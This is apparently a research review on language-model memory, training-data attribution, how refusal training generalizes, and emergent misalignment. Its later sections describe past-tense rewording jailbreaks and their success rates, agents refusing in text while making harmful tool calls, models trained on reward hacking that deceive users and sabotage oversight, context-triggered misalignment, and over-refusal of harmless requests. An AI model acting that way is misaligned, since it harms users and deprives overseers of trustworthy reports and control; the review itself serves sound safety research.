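Cheng and colleagues added Engram to mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many small feed-forward networks, called experts, but use only a few for each token, so most parameters are inactive at any moment. The researchers kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed while moving inactive parameters from experts to tables. The loss was lowest with 20 to 25 percent of the inactive parameters in tables. In a model with about 10 billion parameters, this split lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109.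 Moving more parameters into tables raised the loss again, because a table of fixed phrases cannot replace computation that depends on the wider context.

They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 55 experts instead of 72 and used the freed parameters for tables.

| Test | Experts only | Experts and tables |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 48.8 | 50.7 |
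| PopQA, factual questions | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH, varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| HumanEval, programming | 37.8 | 40.8 |

Scores on the two sets of factual questions improved least, though they should have improved most if the tables simply added room for facts. Cheng and colleagues explain the gains in reasoning by saying that the tables do some of the early layers' work, which leaves more of the network for other tasks. In support of this, the internal representations in the fifth layer of the model with tables were most similar to those in about the twelfth layer of the model without them. Tables also worked better near the start of the network than deeper in it. On a test that requires finding several items in a long text, accuracy rose from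 84.2 to 97.0 percent, which suggests that attention had less local work to do. However, similar representations do not prove that two layers perform the same function.

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables in the finished model, it kept 29 to 44 percent of its scores on factual tests but 81 to 93 percent on reading tests, where the answer is in the prompt. They conclude that the tables are the main store of factual knowledge. This is doubtful, because a model of the same size with experts alone had reached 48.8 on TriviaQA, so the experts can hold most of this knowledge. The tables might identify the person that a name refers to, while other layers hold the facts about that person. Removing the tables would then make those facts unreachable without deleting them. The model had also never trained without its tables, so some of the loss may come from the disruption of removing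 them.

Engram lies between parametric and explicit memory. The rows of its table are trained weights, but the program can tell which rows to use from the tokens alone. This makes large tables practical, because the program can keep the rows in ordinary computer memory until they are used. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed text generation by less than 3 percent. But unlike an entry in Zhao and colleagues' database, a row has no readable content, and several phrases may depend on it.

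### Putting the datastore back into a network

Memory can also move from the external store into a network's weights. Cao and colleagues' Memory Decoder and Wei and colleagues' MLP Memory train a network to reproduce the probabilities that a nearest-neighbor search would return. A developer can then discard the datastore and mix the new network's predictions with the language model's.

A network trained to imitate the neighbor search learns from probabilities over several tokens instead of the single token that appears in the text. In the earlier example about *Great Expectations*, the search gave "Dickens" a probability of 0.91 and "Hardy" 0.09. With an ordinary single-token label, the loss keeps falling as the probability of that token approaches 1. With the neighbor probabilities as the target, a network that gives "Dickens" 0.99 and "Hardy" 0.01 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.42, compared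 with 0.30 for one that matches the target. The imitating network therefore learns a prediction already averaged over similar contexts, which may be why it helped a language model when a network that had memorized every training token did not.

A datastore for about 100 million tokens, with a vector of 768 numbers for each, contains about 77 billion numbers before compression. Cao and colleagues' network had 124 million weights, roughly one for every 620 of those numbers, so it could not hold the stored vectors and compare a new context with each of them. It still lowered the perplexity of GPT-2 small more than the datastore did. Ordinary layers can thus produce much the same benefit as a nearest-neighbor search without performing one. Likewise, if a language model's predictions resemble those of its nearest training contexts, that is not evidence that its weights contain a list of those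 contexts.

Some of the improvement may come from adding a second network, since Xu and colleagues had found that mixing in a second ordinary network helped slightly more than a datastore did. The improvement also doesn't show whether the imitating network learned abstractions that predict which tokens the neighbors will favor or a compact version of the same similarity measure.

Compressing a datastore into weights also makes the memory harder to edit and inspect. A developer can delete a passage from a datastore and know that no later search will return it. After compression, the passage's contribution is spread over weights that also affect predictions in other contexts, and there is no list of neighbors to inspect when a prediction is wrong.

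## Tracing a prediction to the training examples behind it

The path-kernel sum can show how much each training example contributed to a prediction, but computing it requires gradients from throughout training. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics into deep learning in 2017, need only the finished model. They estimate how a prediction would change if a developer retrained the model without one example.

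### The influence formula and the tangent kernel

Let N be the number of training examples, ∇ℓᵢ the gradient of the loss on example i, and H the Hessian of the average training loss, all at the final weights. Removing example i changes the output at a new input x by about

(1/N) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

At the end of training, the loss gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Removing example i upsets this balance, so the weights shift by an amount that depends on the curvature of the loss. H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ gives the direction and relative size of that shift, and multiplying by ∇f(x) converts it into a change in the prediction.

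By the chain rule, ∇ℓᵢ = ℓ′ᵢ∇f(xᵢ), so if H is the identity matrix, the formula becomes (1/N)ℓ′ᵢK(x, xᵢ), where K is the tangent kernel at the end of training.

| | Path-kernel sum | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the example | At every moment of training | Only the error left at the end |
| Similarity to the query | Gradient dot product | Gradient dot product adjusted by the inverse curvature |
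| Result | The example's contribution during training | The effect of a small change in the example's weight |

The curvature term gives rare examples more influence. Take the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with half the squared error as its loss, and suppose that 90 training inputs are (1, 0) and 10 are (0, 1). Choose one example of each kind whose label is 1 above the model's output. For the query (1, 1), the tangent kernel gives both examples the same score. But the curvature is 0.9 along w₁ and 0.1 along w₂, so the formula estimates that removing the common example lowers the prediction by 0.011 and removing the rare one lowers it by 0.1. Retraining without each example in turn gives actual drops of 0.0112 and 0.111.

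The estimate can fail completely for larger changes. The earlier model f(x) = wx, trained on the single example (1, 2), ends with no remaining error, so that example's estimated influence is zero. Adding a second copy would indeed change nothing, but removing the only example would leave the weight at its starting value of zero, and the model would predict 0 for every input. The formula assumes that removing an example has the opposite effect of adding it, which holds only for small changes.

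Large networks also violate the formula's assumptions, because training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and H may not be invertible. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) use a modified curvature matrix that is always invertible. Their scores estimate what would happen if training counted one text slightly more while keeping the model's weights and outputs close to their current values. The researchers expect such local estimates to miss large reorganizations of a network's representation, such as the one behind delayed generalization in modular arithmetic.

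### Sums over saved checkpoints

TracIn, a method that Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows training instead of looking only at its end. It uses checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, and adds up

Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓ(query)·∇ℓᵢ,

with both gradients taken at checkpoint k and ηₖ standing for the amount of training that the checkpoint represents. Each term is a tangent-kernel value multiplied by the loss derivatives at the two inputs. The sum therefore approximates the path-kernel integral, applied to the query's loss instead of its output.

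The estimate's accuracy depends on how well a few checkpoints represent the training between them. For f(x) = wx trained on (1, 2) for four units of time, the example's exact contribution to the output at x = 1 is 1.96. Four checkpoints, one in the middle of each unit, give an estimate of 1.88. Moving them to the start of each unit raises the estimate to 3.11, because the error shrinks a lot before the next checkpoint.

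Gradient dot products are symmetric, so the calculation also works in reverse. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) take gradient steps on a text the model generated, some to raise its loss and some to lower it. They then see which training examples' losses change, and report better results than earlier methods.

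### Kernel machines that imitate a trained network

Another approach is to fit a kernel machine as a stand-in for the trained network. The kernel machine's prediction is a sum over training examples, so each example's contribution is its term in that sum. These contributions are informative about the network only if the two models behave alike.

Storing the gradients is the main practical obstacle. TRAK, a method from 2023, shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves dot products. If the shortened gradients have 10,240 numbers each, the dot product of two gradients of length 1 typically changes by about 0.01. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2024), Engel, Wang and colleagues used this technique on ResNet-18, an image network, and cut the time to compute one kernel from 389 hours to 1.1.

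Their main kernel, the trace-NTK, adds up the tangent kernels for the output classes and normalizes the result so that every input has similarity 1 with itself. They computed it from the finished network and then trained new coefficients on the same data. To compare this kernel model with the network, they ranked the test inputs by the probability each model gave to the correct class. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was between 0.70 and 0.88. If there are no ties, this means the two models order 85 to 94 percent of pairs of inputs the same way. Their test accuracies differed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

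Similar accuracy alone would have been weak evidence. A kernel built from the last layer's representation in BERT-base, a language model adapted to judge whether sentences are grammatical, came within 0.1 points of the network's accuracy. But its rank correlation was only 0.52, compared with 0.81 for the trace-NTK in the same test.

The imitation was worse for a network trained on partly poisoned data. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them all the same label. The trace-NTK's rank correlation was 0.64 on ordinary test images and 0.57 on images with the square. They could still use the kernel to trace the behavior to the poisoned training images. Flagging a test image when at least three of its five most similar training images had the square caught every poisoned image, with almost no false alarms.

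Because the trace-NTK comes from the trained weights, even a close match does not rule out that the network learned an abstraction.

### Training with and without an example

Retraining avoids these approximations, but training a new model for every example would take too much computation. Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained many models on random subsets of the data. Suppose 1,000 models are each trained on a random 70 percent of a set of photographs. Each photograph is then in the training data of about 700 models and missing from that of about 300, so the same models can be used to test every photograph. If the models trained on a photograph classify it correctly 90 percent of the time and the others 20 percent, its influence on itself is 0.7. Feldman and Zhang use this number to measure memorization.

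The same comparison can show whether the prediction for a rare test image depends on a single training image. A large difference is good evidence that it does. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the network may have learned a general rule or may be relying on a near-duplicate of the training image.

### From shared wording to shared meaning

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. A full Hessian for the largest model would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so they approximated the curvature layer by layer and included only the feed-forward layers. For most experiments they searched at least 10 million pretraining passages of 512 tokens each, a small part of the training text.

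The influential passages changed with model size.

| Text the model had to predict | An influential passage for the smallest model | An influential passage for the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant refuses to be shut down | News about a government with "no right to continue existing" | A scene from a novel about a computer that may be lonely |
| Solution to a word problem about selling clips | A court case about elevator clips | A calculation of average numbers of friends |
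| A joke about Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada | A post about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions | Satire about local politics |

For the Bieber joke, the 50 most influential passages for the smallest model all contained keywords from the text, while those for the largest model were satire, parody and fake news. English passages that influenced two English texts had almost no effect on the Korean and Turkish translations in the smallest model, but they had more effect in larger models. This is evidence of abstraction, because the translations share almost no words with the English passages.

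One reason for caution about the trend is that the completions about the AI assistant and the joke came from a larger, fine-tuned model, and the smallest model might never have produced them. Grosse and colleagues also usually skipped passages whose influence came from only a few tokens because these often looked irrelevant, though they did not know whether the influence was an error or a real effect. And for simple facts, such as how economists measure inflation, even the smallest model's most influential passages often contained the answer.

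Even in the largest model, the similarity depended on word order. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", influential passages mentioned the office before the name. Reversing the order of the key phrases reduced the influence to nearly zero. If the model had stored the fact as a relation it could use in either direction, it should have learned from both orders.

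They also checked whether the method could detect plain copying. For six famous quotations and passages, the most influential training texts always contained the exact words. Ordinary responses had no such dominant source. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1 percent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

### Facts and procedures

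*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared how two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, use pretraining documents to answer factual questions and simple mathematical ones. The researchers gave each model 40 questions of each kind and, for every question, ranked 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on the answer. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, slopes of lines and linear equations, and each model was given only the types on which it scored at least 80 percent.

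They looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents. For the factual questions, they found the answer in 55 percent of cases for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found it only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. The sample did contain answers to intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in documents outside the top 500.

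Influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. Code or formulas for finding a slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. For factual questions, a document's influence on one question was mostly uncorrelated with its influence on another.

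Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply learned procedures to these problems instead of retrieving answers. To test whether the correlations came from the questions' similar wording, they repeated the experiment with questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. They attribute some of the original correlation to formatting. Shared wording is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result, but a learned similarity between kinds of calculation would produce the same pattern.

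They also raise the opposite explanation, that reasoning depends on rare documents their sample missed, but consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. For the larger model, the top documents unexpectedly held a larger share of the total influence on mathematical questions than on factual ones, which could be noise. The study covers only pretraining documents, although the answers came from fine-tuned models.

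### Checks by retraining

Researchers can test whether acting on influence scores has the predicted effect before they interpret the scores. Ruis and colleagues removed fine-tuning documents according to their influence and retrained a model with 7 billion weights. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random or by gradient similarity.

A test on toxic language was less successful. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues with Pythia-160M, an open model trained on a billion tokens. Dropping the most influential 10 percent of documents lowered toxicity by at most 10 percent. Dropping half of them lowered it by 33 percent but made perplexity 21 percent worse. The document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated unusual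 tokens. When the researchers instead penalized about 2 percent of the tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion weights. The influence estimates were therefore useful, but they worked better for selecting tokens than whole documents.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) designed a more direct test in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on a full set of sentences and another on the same set without any sentence that had a chosen property, such as the reflexive in "The boy hurt himself" or a fact about a capital city. If only the first model got a test item right, the removed sentences were probably responsible, so a good influence method should rank them highly. The models were GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and each search covered about 5 million sentences.

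On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always have the property. The proportion and kind of relevant examples varied with the property, the model's scale and the influence method. This is the best evidence here on whether the scores find the right texts, because the researchers knew from retraining which sentences mattered. Given these results, a set of influential texts can be read as a clue, but it is risky to treat any one of them as the source of an answer.

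Sindlinger and colleagues summarize earlier work in which simple word matching beat influence methods at retrieving passages that state a fact. The influence scores may still have been correct, because a text that often mentions Warsaw and Poland together may make a model more likely to answer "Warsaw" when asked for Poland's capital, even if the text never calls Warsaw the capital.

Fully open models, whose developers publish the training data, make such checks possible at larger scale. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) scores retrieved training examples for OLMo models with up to 13 billion weights. On a question about who escaped from Alcatraz, the two models with the clearest results were most influenced by relevant pretraining documents. On a question about the musician Foxy Brown's genre, one model's stated confidence depended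 strongly on texts about confidence. These are only two examples, and the method scored only ten retrieved documents per question. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traces answers from an OLMo model with 32 billion weights by matching text, which can find a possible source but can't show that it affected the answer.

*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a way to test directly how pretraining documents affect what OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights learn. Researchers alter selected documents and resume training from a saved checkpoint instead of repeating the whole run. Sindlinger and colleagues report that, in interventions of this kind, removing or anonymizing names suppresses the learning of facts about the entities named, although co-occurring names do not fully explain which facts a model learns. Different attribution methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional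 Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type may give an incomplete account.

### When influence is spread over many examples

A prediction can draw about equally on every training example whether or not the model has learned the underlying relation, so widely spread influence does not establish abstraction. Suppose 1,000 training inputs are each 1 or −1, in equal numbers, and every label is twice its input. A linear model f(x) = wx that starts at zero learns this relation and predicts 20 at x = 10, and every example contributes equally to its path-kernel sum. A weighted average of the labels with an extremely wide Gaussian kernel also gives every example almost the same weight, but it predicts about 0 because the positive and negative labels cancel.

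The way influence is measured can make it look more spread out across training examples. Engel and colleagues never saw a few training images dominate a prediction, so they argue that showing only the top examples is misleading. But they think their normalization caused much of this spread, because influence was distributed differently without it.

Removing a whole class of direct examples gives more decisive evidence. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and transformers still learned this unusual construction from related ones. Another group added invented words to the training text and found that models learned the words' grammar from direct examples but not from indirect ones. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore leave open whether the models in the removal studies generalized or relied on leftover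 patterns among neighboring words.

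## How far safety training reaches from its examples

Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a much smaller set of examples. Some examples show approved answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and others pair a better answer with a worse one. No training set can contain every wording of every harmful request, so developers need the model to behave well in situations unlike the examples. The tangent kernel gives a first estimate of how far each example's effect extends to other inputs.

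### The effect of one training step on other inputs

A small gradient step on example xᵢ changes the output at another input x by about −ηℓ′ᵢK(x, xᵢ), which is one term of the path-kernel sum. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, adapt this to a model that outputs probabilities:

change in log-probabilities at x ≈ −η A(x) K(x, xᵢ) G(xᵢ).

G(xᵢ) is the model's predicted probabilities at xᵢ minus the label, so it measures the remaining error. K is a matrix here because each token has its own score and gradient. A(x) adjusts the result so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

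Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, refuses every harmful request with probability 0.2, and has a fixed kernel that treats both answers alike. Training on one request then raises the probability of refusing that request to 0.99, which adds 5.98 to the log-odds of refusal, log(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds for any other request rise by 5.98 times its relative similarity to the training request.

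| Similarity to the training request | Refusal probability after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 |

Once a model has learned to refuse a harmful request, its error on that request is close to zero, so more training on it would do little to help the model refuse dissimilar ones. A model can therefore refuse every harmful request in its training set and still answer unfamiliar harmful requests. The formula also predicts that a model will refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a problem called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, using only the first token of each answer.

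In a kernel account, two inputs are similar when the model's gradients on them are similar. Two translations of a request can therefore count as similar, while two sentences with nearly the same wording may not. Training can also affect inputs that seem unrelated to the training examples. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's behavior broadly.

### Whether the kernel stays fixed

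The example assumed a fixed kernel. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption on RoBERTa-base, a small language model that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. For comparison, they fitted a kernel machine using the pretrained model's tangent kernel, a measure of similarity that pretraining had already shaped.

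The kernel machine came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. On one set of film reviews, with 16 examples per class, it was 88.3 percent accurate, compared with 89.0 percent for fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning itself behaved like a kernel machine by measuring how much the kernel changed and how well a linearized model matched the fine-tuned one. Eight tasks consistently passed both tests, but the thresholds were loose, since the linearized model only had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

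The kernel did best when Malladi and colleagues turned the task into a natural fill-in-the-blank sentence, such as a review followed by "It was" and a choice between "great" and "terrible". For classifying types of questions, they added only a colon, and the kernel scored 56.0 percent, compared with 80.3 for fine-tuning. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, fine-tuning a very wide pretrained model stays in the fixed-kernel regime if pretraining has nearly solved the task.

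Newer results on larger language models also depend on the training method. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel grew or shrank during fine-tuning but kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its starting value. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning is not always close to linear, but a penalty keeping the weights near their pretrained values can make it so. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards changed a model's features less than supervised fine-tuning did.

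A kernel can change in an important way and still have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original. If a kernel had only two nonzero eigenvalues, one 42 times the other, replacing the smaller one's eigenvector with a direction orthogonal to both original eigenvectors would leave a cosine similarity of 0.9994. None of these experiments measured the kernel during refusal training. But if refusal training does leave the kernel nearly fixed, how far it generalizes depends mostly on which requests pretraining has already made similar.

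### How training on one answer changes others

Ren and Sutherland measured these side effects in models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 questions from public collections of preferred and rejected answers. For 500 of the questions, they tracked the probabilities of the training answer and several alternatives.

| Answer to the question | Probability during supervised fine-tuning |
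|---|---|
| The training answer | Rises throughout |
| A paraphrase of it | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The rejected answer | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The same words in random order | Falls throughout |
| The training answer to a different question | Rises throughout, but more slowly |

At first, training on an answer also raises the probability of similar answers. As the remaining error shrinks, this effect weakens, and further increases in the training answer's probability lower that of its alternatives. As in the last row, a model may answer one question with material it learned for another, which could be one cause of false statements after fine-tuning.

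Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In the experiments, paraphrases of rejected answers lost probability faster than paraphrases of preferred ones, although the model had seen neither in training, so the preference extended beyond the exact wording. But the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell, as did those of all the other answers the researchers tracked in the table's categories.

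Ren and Sutherland explain this with the "squeezing effect". Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and a training step with step size 1 on their scores pushes down only the third. The probabilities become 0.884, 0.114 and 0.002. The second answer loses 40 percent of its probability, even if it was the best one. Pushing down answers that a model would almost never give can therefore make its most likely answer even more likely.

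Training on both answers before DPO reduced the effect by making the rejected answer more probable. ChatGPT rated the resulting model's answers above the standard method's in 69 percent of comparisons after four passes of DPO, and Claude did in 60 percent. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. These measurements mostly cover different answers to the same questions, so they are weaker evidence of how training affects answers to requests in a new form.

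### Refusals in a new wording

Early chat models often stopped refusing when a request changed form. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations. In mismatched generalization, pretraining teaches a model to understand a kind of input that its safety training did not cover, so it can carry out the request but does not refuse. With competing objectives, the model's training to refuse conflicts with its training to follow instructions and continue text naturally. Attacks built on these ideas got GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 to give restricted answers to over 96 percent of the test requests.

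Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that rewording a harmful request in the past tense could be enough to get a model to answer it. GPT-4o answered 1 of 100 harmful requests in their direct form. With up to 20 past-tense rewordings of each request, it answered at least one rewording for 88 of the 100.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and refusals of 394 reworded requests based on 50 harmful behaviors. They tested it on 50 other harmful behaviors and on harmless requests about similar topics.

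| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Harmful behaviors with a successful rewording | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Training on a few hundred examples carried over to new harmful behaviors in the same tense. The rise in over-refusal suggests that this training partly made the model more likely to refuse in general, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. These figures are for models from 2023 and 2024, and later models may handle the change of tense better.

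### Refusals in agents with tools

More recently, *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared chat with agents, which are models that can act by calling software tools. It used matched harmful requests written for both settings. Five open models with 7 to 70 billion weights refused 44 to 76 percent of the requests in chat. When the models had tools, between 10 and 52 percent of the requests they had refused in chat led to an unsafe call. The model with the 10 percent rate rarely used tools, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe.

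In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) changed the setting step by step while keeping the requests the same. The table shows refusal rates for four of their eight models.

| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in text | Told to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
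| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Instructions to act as an agent made little difference on their own, but merely making the tools visible reduced refusals in all eight models. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because a language model judged the replies in the first two conditions, while a program checked for harmful tool calls in the others.

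A model can also refuse in words and act anyway. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models harmful requests and a tool for fetching a web page. In 33.6 percent of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. Fetching a page is less dangerous than sending a payment, but checking only the written answer would have missed the call. Three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, called the tool for 21 to 44 percent of the harmful requests and 93 to 99 percent of harmless requests with the same web addresses, so harmfulness did affect their decisions. These studies did not test the strongest models of 2026.

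### Missing concept or missing trigger

Safety training may fail in a new setting because the model has no concept of harm that applies there. Alternatively, the model may have such a concept but either not connect it to refusal or connect it too weakly to outweigh a tendency to comply. Suppose a model represents harm as a number h between 0 and 1, and its log-odds of refusal are 4h − 2 in chat and 4h − 6 with tools. For a clearly harmful request, h is 1 in both settings, but the probability of refusal falls from 0.88 in chat to 0.12 with tools. Further training would only need to raise the constant in the tool setting. If h were 0 for harmful requests with tools, training would first have to teach the model a concept of harm that applies there.

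To distinguish these cases, researchers look for harm and refusal separately in a model's internal vectors. A common method is to average the vectors for harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The two groups differ along the resulting direction, which researchers can add or remove to see whether the model's behavior changes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found the harm signal mainly at the end of the user's instruction and the refusal signal in the tokens after it. Some attacks suppressed refusal without fully reversing the harm signal.

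Rodríguez and colleagues found the same separation in agents. When the models had tools, a classifier could still read harmfulness from their internal vectors, but the models needed a much stronger harm signal before they refused. This is good evidence that the models had not simply lost the concept of harmfulness. It is weaker evidence that the concept is abstract, because the request had the same wording with and without tools, and a classifier can detect information that the model does not use.

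Gupta and colleagues found that the refusal signal was weaker in tool use than in chat in four of five models, and that a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. When they restored the signal to its chat level, they prevented 13 to 90 percent of unsafe calls, but less than half in most models. Where this worked, the model usually made no call at all rather than a safer one. The weak signal therefore explains some of the unsafe calls, and other influences on tool use explain much of the rest.

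### Where refusals carry over

Refusals often transfer between languages, even though the wording changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents translations in similar ways but must represent different tenses differently. If so, in kernel terms, learning to refuse a request in English would also change the answer to the same request in French. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested this by using a refusal direction from one language to change behavior in others. The direction worked almost perfectly among languages in which the model already refused reliably.

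Refusal directions do not always transfer between languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to the languages tested, using a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights. Directions from languages with at least partly reliable refusals transferred broadly, but those from languages in which the model seldom refused did not reliably work in any language. Two directions could also be geometrically similar without having the same effect, so similarity does not guarantee that behavior will transfer.

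Nawal and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether refusals learned in chat carry over to tool calls. They fine-tuned their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tool calls, and the test used different harmful requests. The three largest drops in the rate of harmful calls were 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. These three models still made at least 94.9 percent of the harmless calls. Training a model to refuse in text can therefore also reduce its harmful tool calls.

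The other four models gave no clear result. Two stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, one repeated fragments of tool calls, and one made fewer calls, both harmful and harmless. Unless a model keeps making harmless calls, a drop in harmful ones is not evidence that it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, so they call the experiment a pilot.

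## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behavior broadly

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change its answers to questions that seem unrelated to that task. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers included no warning about it. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised Nazis, recommended crimes or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that did not involve code.

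*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20 percent for eight selected questions and 6 percent for 48 questions chosen in advance. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded garbled text.

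Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. The effect also largely disappeared when the users asked for the same insecure code as material for a security course. Since the code in the two insecure-code datasets was nearly identical, the wording of the answers cannot explain the difference.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect when they fine-tuned models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. They also trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. Because a grader's score carries much less information than a written answer, they suspect that training drew on something already in the model.

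Fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment even when the training answers aren't deliberately bad. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted online. The most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, and the most downvoted caused more. The researchers relate emergent misalignment to "weird generalization", in which other narrow behavior in the training data also leads to broader changes. Betley and colleagues described weird generalization in a separate 2025 paper.

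### Reward hacking and hidden triggers

Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on a task, is a more realistic source of bad training examples. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems. These models showed no misalignment on the main test, but they deceived users more often and were more likely to sabotage oversight.

Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, used a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt states that cheating is allowed on the task, much as the security-course version made insecure code a legitimate request. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) confirms that inoculation prompting can remove misalignment on standard tests and reports that Anthropic has used it in training its production models. However, the paper also found that the method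 can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen similar behavior in a model that received ordinary alignment training after it had learned to cheat.

Dubiński and colleagues also diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested the models on the usual questions, with and without an instruction to put the answer in a Python template.

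| Model | Usual questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python template, 20% insecure code | Python template, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The trigger can also be a topic. After fine-tuning on recipes, 20 percent of which were for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7 percent of messages about being bored on a fishing trip and to none of the messages about being bored on a road trip.

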